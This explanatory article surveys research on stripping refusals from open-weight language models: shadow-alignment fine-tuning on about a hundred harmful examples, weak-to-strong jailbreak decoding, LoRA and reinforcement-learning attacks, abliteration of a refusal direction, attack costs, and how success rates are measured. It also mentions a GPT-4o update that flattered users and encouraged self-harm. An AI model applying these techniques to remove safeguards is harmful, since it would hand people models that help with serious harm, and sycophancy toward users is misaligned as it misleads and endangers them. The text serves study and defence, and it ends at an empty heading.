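# Removing safeguards from open-weight language models: shadow alignment and weak-to-strong jailbreaks

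## What changes when a model's weights can be downloaded?

Anyone can download, run and change the weights, or trained parameters, of an open-weight language model. Developers usually train such models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon or running a fraud. The downloaded model keeps these refusals, but whoever downloads it can remove them. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) retrained several of these models on a few harmful examples until they complied. A few months later, in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) used small models to steer a large model's output and made it comply without changing its weights. (A jailbreak is any method of getting answers that a model's training taught it to refuse.) Both attacks use ordinary features of how language models produce text and how developers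 train them.

People often call these models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and pipeline. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "open-weight" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They also point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release.

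### From weights to words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. From the text so far, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next. The weights are the numbers the model multiplies its inputs by throughout this calculation, and a large model has billions of them.

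Logits can be of any size, including negative, so one more step turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. Suppose a reply to a harmful request could begin with only three tokens, "Sorry" with a logit of 4, "Sure" with 2 and "The" with 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so "Sorry" gets a probability of 84%, "Sure" 11% and "The" 4%. If we add 3 to the logit of "Sure" and leave the others as they are, "Sure" rises to 72% and "Sorry" drops to 27%. This changes the probabilities of the opening word but not what the model has learned about the topic of the request.

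Decoding is the procedure that picks a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The simplest rule is to always pick the most likely token. Most software instead picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely tokens, so a model can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. The developer of a hosted service decides how much of this procedure users can adjust, but anyone who downloads the model controls all of it.

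### Where the knowledge comes from, and where the refusals come from

In pretraining, the developer trains the model on trillions of tokens of text, repeatedly adjusting its weights to make the actual next token more probable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies suggesting that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and others that found this knowledge hard to remove afterwards.

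A freshly pretrained model continues text but follows instructions poorly. Developers therefore train it further on example requests with good answers, and on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Safety training uses the same methods, with harmful requests and refusals included in the data. All of this takes a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which about a thousand examples were enough to get a model to follow instructions, on the assumption that the model already had the knowledge and the later training only triggered its use. If this is roughly right, safety training changes what a model will say far more than what it knows, so a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

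Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. The usual goal is to raise the probability of each token of the desired answer, given the request and the answer so far:

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is a request, $y$ the desired answer, $y_t$ its token at position $t$ and $\Phi$ the weights. The objective is the same whether the desired answers are case summaries, polite refusals or instructions for a crime. Safety training has no special status in the mathematics that would protect it from the next round of training.

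Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight, and it is expensive mainly because of memory: for each weight in training, the usual software also stores running averages of past adjustments. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, put the requirement for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, at 1.2 terabytes. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For one such matrix $W_0$ the method trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses

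$$W = W_0 + BA$$

in place of $W_0$. The saving is easy to work out from the sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as typical. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a "rank" of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, one 256th as many.

GPT-3 has larger matrices, and Hu and colleagues adapted only some of them, so the number of trained weights fell by a factor of up to 10,000. Training memory fell to 350 gigabytes, and the saved add-on took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. Quality matched or beat full fine-tuning on the models they tested. Once training ends, the add-on can be summed into the original weights, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before. The frozen weights still have to fit in memory,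 so changing a large model still takes a lot of memory, though much less than full fine-tuning.

### A served model and a downloaded one

When a developer serves a model, the weights stay on the developer's machines, and users send text through a website or a programming interface. The developer can therefore screen requests and answers with separate filters, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can also withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when the comparison was written, because nothing reliably stops people from using and sharing the copies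 they already have.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | In the weights | Travels with the model, though a user can supply the missing material |
| Safety training | In the weights | Travels with the model, but further training can undo it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Around the model | The user can switch them off |
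| Monitoring and account checks | Around the model | The developer loses them; a download platform may run its own |
| Correction or withdrawal | Around the model | Does not reach existing copies |

Safety training and the filtering of training data both continue to apply after a model's release, because their effects are in the weights. Tse and colleagues write that only safety training does, though elsewhere they rank data filtering among the most durable defences available. Safeguards in the weights may not hold, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, describes mitigation techniques for open-weight models as immature and notes that people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse protective changes to it.

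The two kinds of deployment overlap more than the table shows. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through a paid interface, and Tse and colleagues note that this too can override its refusals, though the developer can still notice and cut off access. Filters also remain somewhat useful after a download, because they prevent accidental misuse and deter people who would not know how to remove them. The openness that removes these controls also lets outside researchers study a model's inner workings and lets a hospital, for example, run a model without sending patient records elsewhere.

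### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers usually report how well a safeguard stands up as an attack success rate: the share of harmful test requests that a judge counts as answered. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it, in slightly simplified form, as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{some } t \le K \text{ has } J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

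for $n$ requests, up to $K$ attempts at each, and a judge $J$ that gives 1 if response $y_{it}$ to request $q_i$ counts as a success. Two choices in this formula can move the result a long way.

An attack's measured success rate depends partly on the number of attempts. If a single try succeeds with a probability of 1% and tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in 90 tries is about 60%. The rate also depends on the judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model with written instructions, or a person. Nguyen and colleagues tested three open-weight models with an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model graded the answers for refusal, specificity and persuasiveness.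 On one of the models, 31 of 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

Most papers do not settle what the judge should look for. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers and found that five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. They then ran eight automatic judges on identical responses. For an attack that adds a computed string of text to the prompt, the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge and model, and two judges ranked the same two models in opposite order. For an attack that alters the model's internal activations, the rate was at least 58 percentage points higher under every judge. A very large gap measured on the same requests can therefore persist when the judge changes, but a gap of a few points may come only from the choice of judge. Chouldechova,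 Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates are between unlike quantities.

Even a careful judge mostly records whether the model complied, so a success rate of 99% is compatible with answers that are wrong or useless. In Wan and colleagues' human labels, a response to a request about weapons or hacking counted as a success if it gave steps, even if the steps would not work. Checking whether they would work takes expertise that few annotators have, and for some topics a laboratory. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, and that existing evaluation methods overstated the jailbreaks' effectiveness compared with human judgement.

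### What an attacker can reach

A threat model describes what an attacker can access, what they want and what resources they have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies access using terms from software security. Black-box access means a user can only send inputs and read outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this the weakest form of access to a trained model. Grey-box access also shows the user some internal information, such as the probabilities of the next token. White-box access means a user can see and change the weights and internal activations (the intermediate values of the calculation), for instance by fine-tuning. Everyone who downloads a model has white-box access to it, so a test that only sends prompts simulates a weaker attacker than someone who has downloaded the model.

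People's resources also limit what they can do with downloaded weights. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to well-resourced actors with computing power comparable to a developer's. Most people don't have the hardware and skill to run and retrain the largest open-weight models. But they may not need to, because once a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, an ordinary user only needs to download it.

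Shadow alignment changes a model's weights. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on about a hundred harmful questions with answers. The models then complied with harmful requests and still handled ordinary ones well.

The weak-to-strong jailbreak changes the large model's decoding without changing its weights. Zhao and colleagues ran a safe small model and an unsafe one alongside the large model, and at each token used the difference between the small models' predictions to shift the large model's probabilities.

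## How does a little fine-tuning undo safety training?

Yang and colleagues published the shadow alignment attack in October 2023. They fine-tuned all the weights of each of eight chat models on a hundred questions with compliant answers. The models had 7 or 13 billion weights and came from five organisations in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. They reported that training took one hour on one graphics processor. The developers had put far more work into the safeguards. Meta, for instance, had trained Llama-2-13B-Chat in five rounds on about 100,000 safety examples.

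In the paper's metaphor, safety training is armour and the "shadow" is the harmful ability that remains underneath. The name is unrelated to deceptive alignment, the hypothetical case of a model that behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. A model that has undergone shadow alignment complies openly with harmful requests.

The team asked each model 200 harmful questions before and after the attack. The questions came from three categories that the training examples had left out (illegal activity, hate speech and malware), so a model could not answer them by repeating what it had just learned. Because some models opened with a refusal and then answered anyway, the team filtered the responses with rules and then checked the rest by hand. The violation rate is the share of questions that a model answered.

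| Model | Violations before | Violations after | Benchmark average before | Benchmark average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 98.5% | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 99.5% | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 25.5% | 99.0% | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| Baichuan 2-7B-Chat | 18.0% | 98.0% | 49.1 | 48.4 |
| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | 19.0% | 99.5% | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| InternLM-7B-Chat | 14.0% | 99.0% | 46.2 | 48.8 |
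| Vicuna-7B | 18.0% | 99.5% | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 8.0% | 98.5% | 55.1 | 55.0 |

The attack nearly eliminated the considerable differences in how often the models answered questions. Llama-2-13B-Chat had refused every question, but afterward it answered about as many as models that had initially answered one in five.

The team then varied the number of examples on Llama-2-13B-Chat. The violation rate was 93% with 50 examples, 99.5% with 100, and 100% with both 500 and 2,000. Going beyond 100 barely raised the violation rate, and the model's score on a test of truthful answers fell as the training set grew. Variety also mattered little, since drawing 100 examples from two categories instead of ten only lowered an automatic harmfulness score from 0.0153 to 0.0138.

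### What the models kept

The attack matters more because it leaves the models' other abilities largely intact. The benchmark averages in the table barely change across six tests, which cover factual knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning, reading, common sense and questions in several languages. Some individual scores changed more. Baichuan 2-7B lost 6.3 points on common sense and 4.7 on the multilingual test, but gained 7.9 on reasoning. Llama-2-13B-Chat dropped from 43.1 to 40.6 in arithmetic. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 and a model trained to predict human preferences judge answers to everyday instructions, and found no obvious difference between the original and attacked models.

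All the training examples were in English, but the effect carried over to other languages. The attack raised the share of test questions that Llama-2-13B-Chat answered from 19.5% to 98.5% in Chinese and from 19.0% to 92.5% in French. For Baichuan 2-13B-Chat, the share rose from 7.0% to 88.0% in Chinese and from 17.5% to 97.0% in French. Before the attack, Llama had refused every question in English but answered some in Chinese and French, so its safety training already had gaps in other languages.

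Each example was also a single question with a single answer. To see whether the effect lasted through a conversation, two annotators continued 30 exchanges that had begun with an unsafe answer. In 28 of them the second answer was unsafe too, and the share of unsafe answers fell slightly by the fourth answer.

### What an update does

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the desired answer one token at a time. For a single token, the quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the desired token. The loss changes with each logit as follows:

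$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y]$$

The last term is 1 for the desired token and 0 for all others. Suppose again that a reply to a harmful request can open only with "Sorry" (84%), "Sure" (11%) or "The" (4%), and that the training example opens with "Sure". The formula gives −0.89 for "Sure", 0.84 for "Sorry" and 0.04 for "The". Training moves each logit in the opposite direction, so "Sure" goes up, "Sorry" goes down by nearly as much, and "The" hardly moves. If we subtract these numbers from the logits once, the probability of "Sorry" falls to 53% and that of "Sure" rises to 41%. A second step brings "Sure" to 67% and "Sorry" to 28%. The step is larger when the desired token is less likely, so training changes the logits most on the requests that the model refuses most firmly.

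Real training adjusts the weights and not the logits, and a model uses the same weights for every request. A change made for one request therefore affects others. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, write out this effect for one small update. In simplified notation, training on a request $x$ shifts the model's internal state $h$ for another request $x'$ by approximately

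$$\Delta h(x') = -\eta \, J(x') \, J(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_h L(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $J(x)$ is a table of how strongly the state for $x$ responds to each weight, and $\nabla_h L(x)$ is the direction of change in that state that increases the loss. The update moves the state for $x'$ almost as far as the state for $x$ if both states depend on the weights in much the same way. It barely moves the state for $x'$ if they depend on different weights, because the product of the two tables is then close to zero.

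Yang and colleagues' results look like the first case. None of their hundred examples dealt with malware, yet training on them removed refusals about malware too. Researchers have offered several explanations for why refusals on unrelated topics depend on the same weights. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer.

### How much the violation rate establishes

Like most such figures, the 99.5% rate mainly shows that the models stopped refusing. Yang and colleagues did have two annotators grade the harm in the answers, and 76% received the highest of five grades and 18% the next. But nobody checked whether the malware would have run.

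Part of the training material was also milder than "a hundred harmful examples" suggests. The team took its categories from OpenAI's usage policy of the time, which restricted legal, financial and health advice as well as fraud and violence. One sample question in the paper is about how to evict a tenant legally. The team held out three categories for testing, and three of the ten left for training covered ordinary advice of this kind. This doesn't inflate the violation rate, because the test questions came from plainly harmful categories.

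A very similar experiment with a stricter measure gave a lower figure. In the same month, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, collected 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that OpenAI or Meta prohibited. They had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counted only the answers that scored 5. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave such answers to 0.3% of the instructions before fine-tuning, 50.0% after training on ten harmful examples, 80.3% after fifty and 80.0% after a hundred. Yang and colleagues had reported 98.5% for the same model. The questions and the training differed as well as the judge, so the gap can't be attributed to the judge alone, but 80% is probably closer to the share of answers that a demanding reader would call fully harmful.

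The ten-example attack on Llama took just five updates to the weights. Qi and colleagues also ran it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's paid interface, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. They then wrote ten examples with no harmful content, which only trained the model to put obedience first. Fine-tuning on these raised Llama's rate from 0% to as much as 72.1%.

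Both studies used small open-weight models, so they didn't show whether a larger model's safety training would hold up better. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) tested this by using low-rank adaptation to fine-tune the most capable open-weight model Meta had released by then. On 783 harmful questions in seven categories, the original model refused 744 and the fine-tuned one refused 5. The researchers later added 103 questions about copyright, a topic missing from their training examples, and the fine-tuned model still refused only 1.9% of the whole set. Its scores on two general benchmarks were each one percentage point higher than the original model's.

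They counted refusals largely by searching for stock phrases, but a person also read all 886 responses from the fine-tuned model and added the refusals that the search had missed. They then compared the attack with a simple prompt trick. On a separate set of 520 requests, the original Llama 2-Chat models still refused between 35% and 55% of them when the prompt included the trick. The fine-tuned 7- and 70-billion-weight models, tested with the same trick, refused none of them.

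### Losing safety by accident

People fine-tune open-weight models every day for ordinary purposes, and this can also weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for a single pass on each of three widely used datasets, two of everyday instructions and one of questions about images, using Meta's recommended settings. The share of answers with the worst harmfulness score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% and from 0.6% to 12.1% after training on the instruction datasets, and from 0% to 18.8% after training on the image dataset. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and from 4.5% to 23.9% after training on the same two instruction datasets.

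These losses are much smaller than those from a deliberate attack, but the people who cause them have no reason to look for them. Qi and colleagues give the example of a school that adapts a model as a tutor, trusts the developer's safety training and doesn't retest the model. Training settings more aggressive than the recommended ones made the losses worse. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning lost more protection than other categories in every case the researchers tried.

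Fine-tuning may undo safety training in at least three ways. The new training may overwrite the old, a dataset that rewards helpfulness may pull the model away from refusing, or a dataset that looks harmless may contain harmful samples. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) examined models that work with both images and text, and found a few harmful samples in their training data. Removing those samples and retraining the models restored only part of the lost safety. The samples seem to do the most harm under low-rank adaptation. Models trained that way were less safe than fully fine-tuned ones when the samples were included, and about equally safe when they were removed.

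Someone who wants to keep the refusals can mix safety examples into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added a thousand of them to the first everyday dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 22.1% instead of 31.8%, still four times its starting point. Adding safety examples worked better against the hundred-example attack, where a hundred of them cut the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. But someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals will leave the safety examples out.

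By 2026, researchers had found a way to cause this loss of safety deliberately. Guo and colleagues took a thousand harmless questions with harmless answers and altered the answers to disrupt the way a model continues a refusal once it has begun one. They tried this on 13 open-weight models with between 0.6 billion and 72 billion weights, and on three commercial models. Safety scores, where higher means safer, fell by about 50 percentage points on average. On one set of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 94% to 34% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 100% to 66%.

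Plain fine-tuning did less damage in Guo and colleagues' comparison, but how much less depended on the test. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety score from 94% to 88% on one set of harmful requests and from 79% to 35% on another. Someone who tested the model on only the first set would have concluded that its safeguards were nearly intact. However, the result is weaker than shadow alignment's in one important respect. Guo and colleagues did not try to preserve the models' general abilities, and a model that answers everything badly would also score low on safety.

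### What the attack costs

Qi and colleagues paid OpenAI less than 20 cents for the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lermen and colleagues spent under $200 on the 70-billion-weight model, including generating their examples and renting one graphics processor. Training such a model from scratch costs several orders of magnitude more.

The price then fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts the processor time needed to remove a model's safety training at hundreds of hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. It reports using standard methods to remove the refusals from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and from the 8-billion-weight version in five minutes for less than 50 cents. Newer methods cut the times to 30 minutes and one minute. The $2.50 covers only the processor, so it isn't quite comparable with the earlier price for a 70-billion-weight model, but a hobbyist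 could afford either.

Most users don't need to run the training themselves, because it produces an add-on of less than 100 megabytes that anyone with a copy of the original model can attach.

### Newer models and reasoning models

Llama 2 is now several generations old, and developers have since changed how they train models to refuse. Many recent models are also reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In principle, a model could use those steps to identify harmful requests. *The dark deep side of DeepSeek* (February 2025) describes itself as the first investigation of fine-tuning attacks on reasoning models.

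*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to remove the safeguards from gpt-oss, its own open-weight reasoning model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Here, answers scored higher for complying with unsafe requests. Although the model had been through extensive safety training, its refusals fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

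Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, took the same approach to its limit. The Microsoft team needed no example answers and only one prompt, which was fairly mild. For that prompt the model writes a group of answers, and a second model gives each answer a score $r_i$. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

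where $\mu$ is the average score in the group and $\sigma$ the spread. Training raises the probability of the answers that score above average, in proportion to $\hat{A}_i$. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour, which helps to preserve its other abilities.

The team tried this on 15 models with 7 to 20 billion weights, including several reasoning models. The smaller gpt-oss model, with 20 billion weights, almost stopped refusing harmful requests. Its attack success rate rose from 13% to 93% on a benchmark with 44 categories of harmful request, with no category ending below 60%. On three other benchmarks, it rose from about zero to between 91% and 96%. But on StrongREJECT, which is designed to discount empty or useless answers, it reached only 46%, or 61% after training on a larger set of prompts.

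The model kept most of its abilities. On five of six general benchmarks, its score either improved or fell by no more than two percentage points. The exception was a test of following precise instructions, where the single-prompt version's score fell from 69% to 59%.

Other fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, but it is less clear whether training a model to reason does. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, and raises the possibility that reasoning training is responsible. But it also notes that R1 had not gone through extensive safety training, which could explain the difference by itself.

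Results on reasoning models are also hard to compare because many of these models can answer with or without intermediate reasoning steps. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reports that tampering tests rarely state which mode was used, even though the mode measurably changes the outcome and an attacker can choose it.

Apart from OpenAI's test of its own model, these studies cover models of up to 72 billion weights. The largest open-weight models now have many times that number and take much more hardware to fine-tune. It is not known whether their refusals are also harder to remove, but the older results give little reason to expect it. Lermen and colleagues attacked Llama 2-Chat at 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and removed refusals as completely from the largest model as from the smallest.

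## Why is so small a change enough?

Meta trained Llama-2-13B-Chat on about 100,000 safety examples, and Yang and colleagues undid that training with 100 harmful ones. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Safety training may change little beyond the opening words of an answer. Refusal may depend on a few features of the model's internal state, or on a small share of its weights. Or the attack may need to change little because the model already had the harmful knowledge. Most experiments testing these ideas used Llama 2 and other models from the same period.

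### The opening words

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know where in an answer a safe model and an unsafe one differ. They gave both models the same question and the same beginning of an answer, and compared the probabilities for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the safe model's probability for token $y$ and $Q(y)$ the unsafe model's. The divergence is zero if the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as $Q$ gives less probability to tokens that are likely under $P$. Suppose the safe model opens with "Sorry" (84%), "Sure" (11%) or "The" (4%), while the unsafe model gives these words 27%, 72% and 1%. The divergence is then 0.81. If both models then continue from "Sure", and the safe model gives three possible next words 60%, 30%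 and 10% while the unsafe model gives them 65%, 27% and 8%, the divergence is less than 0.01.

The team compared the safe model with an unsafe one, a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat that it had fine-tuned until the copy answered over 95% of malicious questions. Averaged over 500 samples, the divergence between the two models was largest at the start of the answer and then fell. They also shared more than half of their ten most likely tokens, and the overlap increased as the answer got longer. Once an answer had begun harmfully, the safe model tended to continue it, and the weak-to-strong jailbreak builds on this observation.

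These curves are only weak evidence about safety. Any two related models may agree more as the text they share gets longer, because that text increasingly determines what comes next. Zhao and colleagues also found that Llama-2-13B-Chat diverged more from the unsafe 7-billion-weight model than the safe 7-billion-weight model did, and took this as a sign that the larger model resists harmful input better. But models of different sizes differ in many other ways.

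Experiments that change the opening words give stronger evidence. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) used the same 330 harmful instructions as Qi's 2023 fine-tuning study. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response to 96.1% of them with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully. When the researchers made its answers begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the pretrained Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Changing only the first few words can therefore make a pretrained model look almost as safe as a safety-trained one.

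The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ shows why training might settle for this. If $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest, then

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make a full harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the probability that the model begins one. The probability that it finishes a harmful answer once it has begun can stay close to 1. Ordinary safety training does little to correct this, partly because people rarely write example answers that start helping with a crime and then refuse. When training instead scores the model's own answers, a model that consistently opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning for the training to penalise.

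If this account is right, a safety-trained model should comply with a harmful request once its answer has started harmfully. Qi and colleagues began Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with text from a harmful answer, and the attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens and 57.0% with forty. They also measured the loss at each token during a fine-tuning attack with a hundred harmful examples. The loss and the resulting updates were largest for the first few tokens, to which the model had assigned the lowest probability. The success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

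Accidental losses of safety show a similar pattern. The success rate reached 22.1% after ten updates on a harmless dataset of conversation summaries, and only 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suspect that stock openings are the cause here too. Chat models learn to start ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the summaries have no such opening. Training therefore sharply changes the probabilities of the first tokens, and this may disrupt refusals, which begin in the same positions.

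### A model with deeper refusals

Qi and colleagues then tried to make the safety training reach further into the answer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions. In half of the cases, the answer started harmfully and switched to a refusal after up to a hundred tokens. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness, which dropped only slightly. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The table gives the attack success rate on the 330 instructions.

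| Attack | Original model | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the answer with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Starting the answer with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding a computed string to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Trying many decoding settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% |
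| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The deeper training nearly stopped the attacks that skip the opening words, and it prevented most of the accidental damage. But deliberate fine-tuning still succeeded more than half the time, so shallow refusals explain much of the problem, but probably not all of it. The test may understate what deeper training can do. Meta's safety data isn't public, so the team had to add the training to a finished model instead of training one from the start.

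Another of their experiments does link fine-tuning attacks to the first few tokens of a response. They changed the training objective so that the probabilities of the first five tokens had to stay close to the original model's. Fine-tuning on the hundred harmful examples then gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the normal objective. When they applied only a weak limit to every token, the rate was 86.2%. A company that sells fine-tuning through an API could impose the limit on the first five tokens, but someone who has the weights can use the normal objective.

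Newer work suggests that the depth of refusals depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how strongly a staged training method and a standard one suppress unsafe tokens. Between the 20th and the 100th token of a response, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one. The model trained with the staged method also resisted harmful openings better.

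*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. These signs are hard to detect at the words of the answer itself, but they appear when researchers insert the marker that opens the assistant's turn. So a model may still represent an answer as harmful while continuing it, and "shallow" describes its output better than its internal state.

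### A direction for refusal

As a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, and each layer adds to these numbers. We can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If harmful and harmless requests tend to land in different parts of that space, the line from one group's average to the other's gives a direction.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated such a direction for each of 13 chat models. With $h(x)$ for the model's state on request $x$, and $\mathcal{H}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ for the sets of harmful and harmless requests, it is

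$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} h(x) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}} h(x)$$

To remove the direction, they subtracted from every state the part that points along it. This operation is a projection:

$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1.

A two-dimensional example shows what this does. Suppose the harmful requests average (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request at (5, 5) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along $\hat{r}$, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6). A harmless request at (2, 0) has a component of only 1.2 along $\hat{r}$, and becomes (1.28, −0.96). Both requests are now at zero along the refusal direction, but their positions at right angles to it, 1 and 1.6, have not changed. A real model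 has thousands of these other dimensions, which is why so much of what it can do may survive.

The models came from five families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. They refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions at first, and far fewer once the team removed the direction. When the team added the direction to the models' states, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous. Changing the direction therefore changes whether a model refuses.

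Removing the direction permanently, usually by editing the weights, is known as abliteration. Arditi and colleagues compared the edited and original versions of the largest model in each family. On tests of general knowledge, science questions and arithmetic, the edited models scored between 1.4 percentage points lower and 1.5 points higher than the originals. All five scored lower on a test of truthful answers, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The researchers point out that this test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, where refusing may raise a model's score. Yang and colleagues had seen a similar drop after fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues consider every available measure of a chat model's coherence flawed, so the edit may do more damage than these tests detected.

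The edit worked less evenly on a second set of 159 harmful requests. For three Qwen models, the attack success rate was between 78.0% and 84.3%. For the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, it was 22.6%, 6.9% and 4.4% when the test included Meta's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Without the system prompt, the rates were 79.9%, 61.0% and 62.9%. An attacker can leave out the system prompt, so the higher rates are the relevant ones for risk. The lower rates suggest that Llama 2 could refuse in some way that did not depend on this direction.

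### More than one direction

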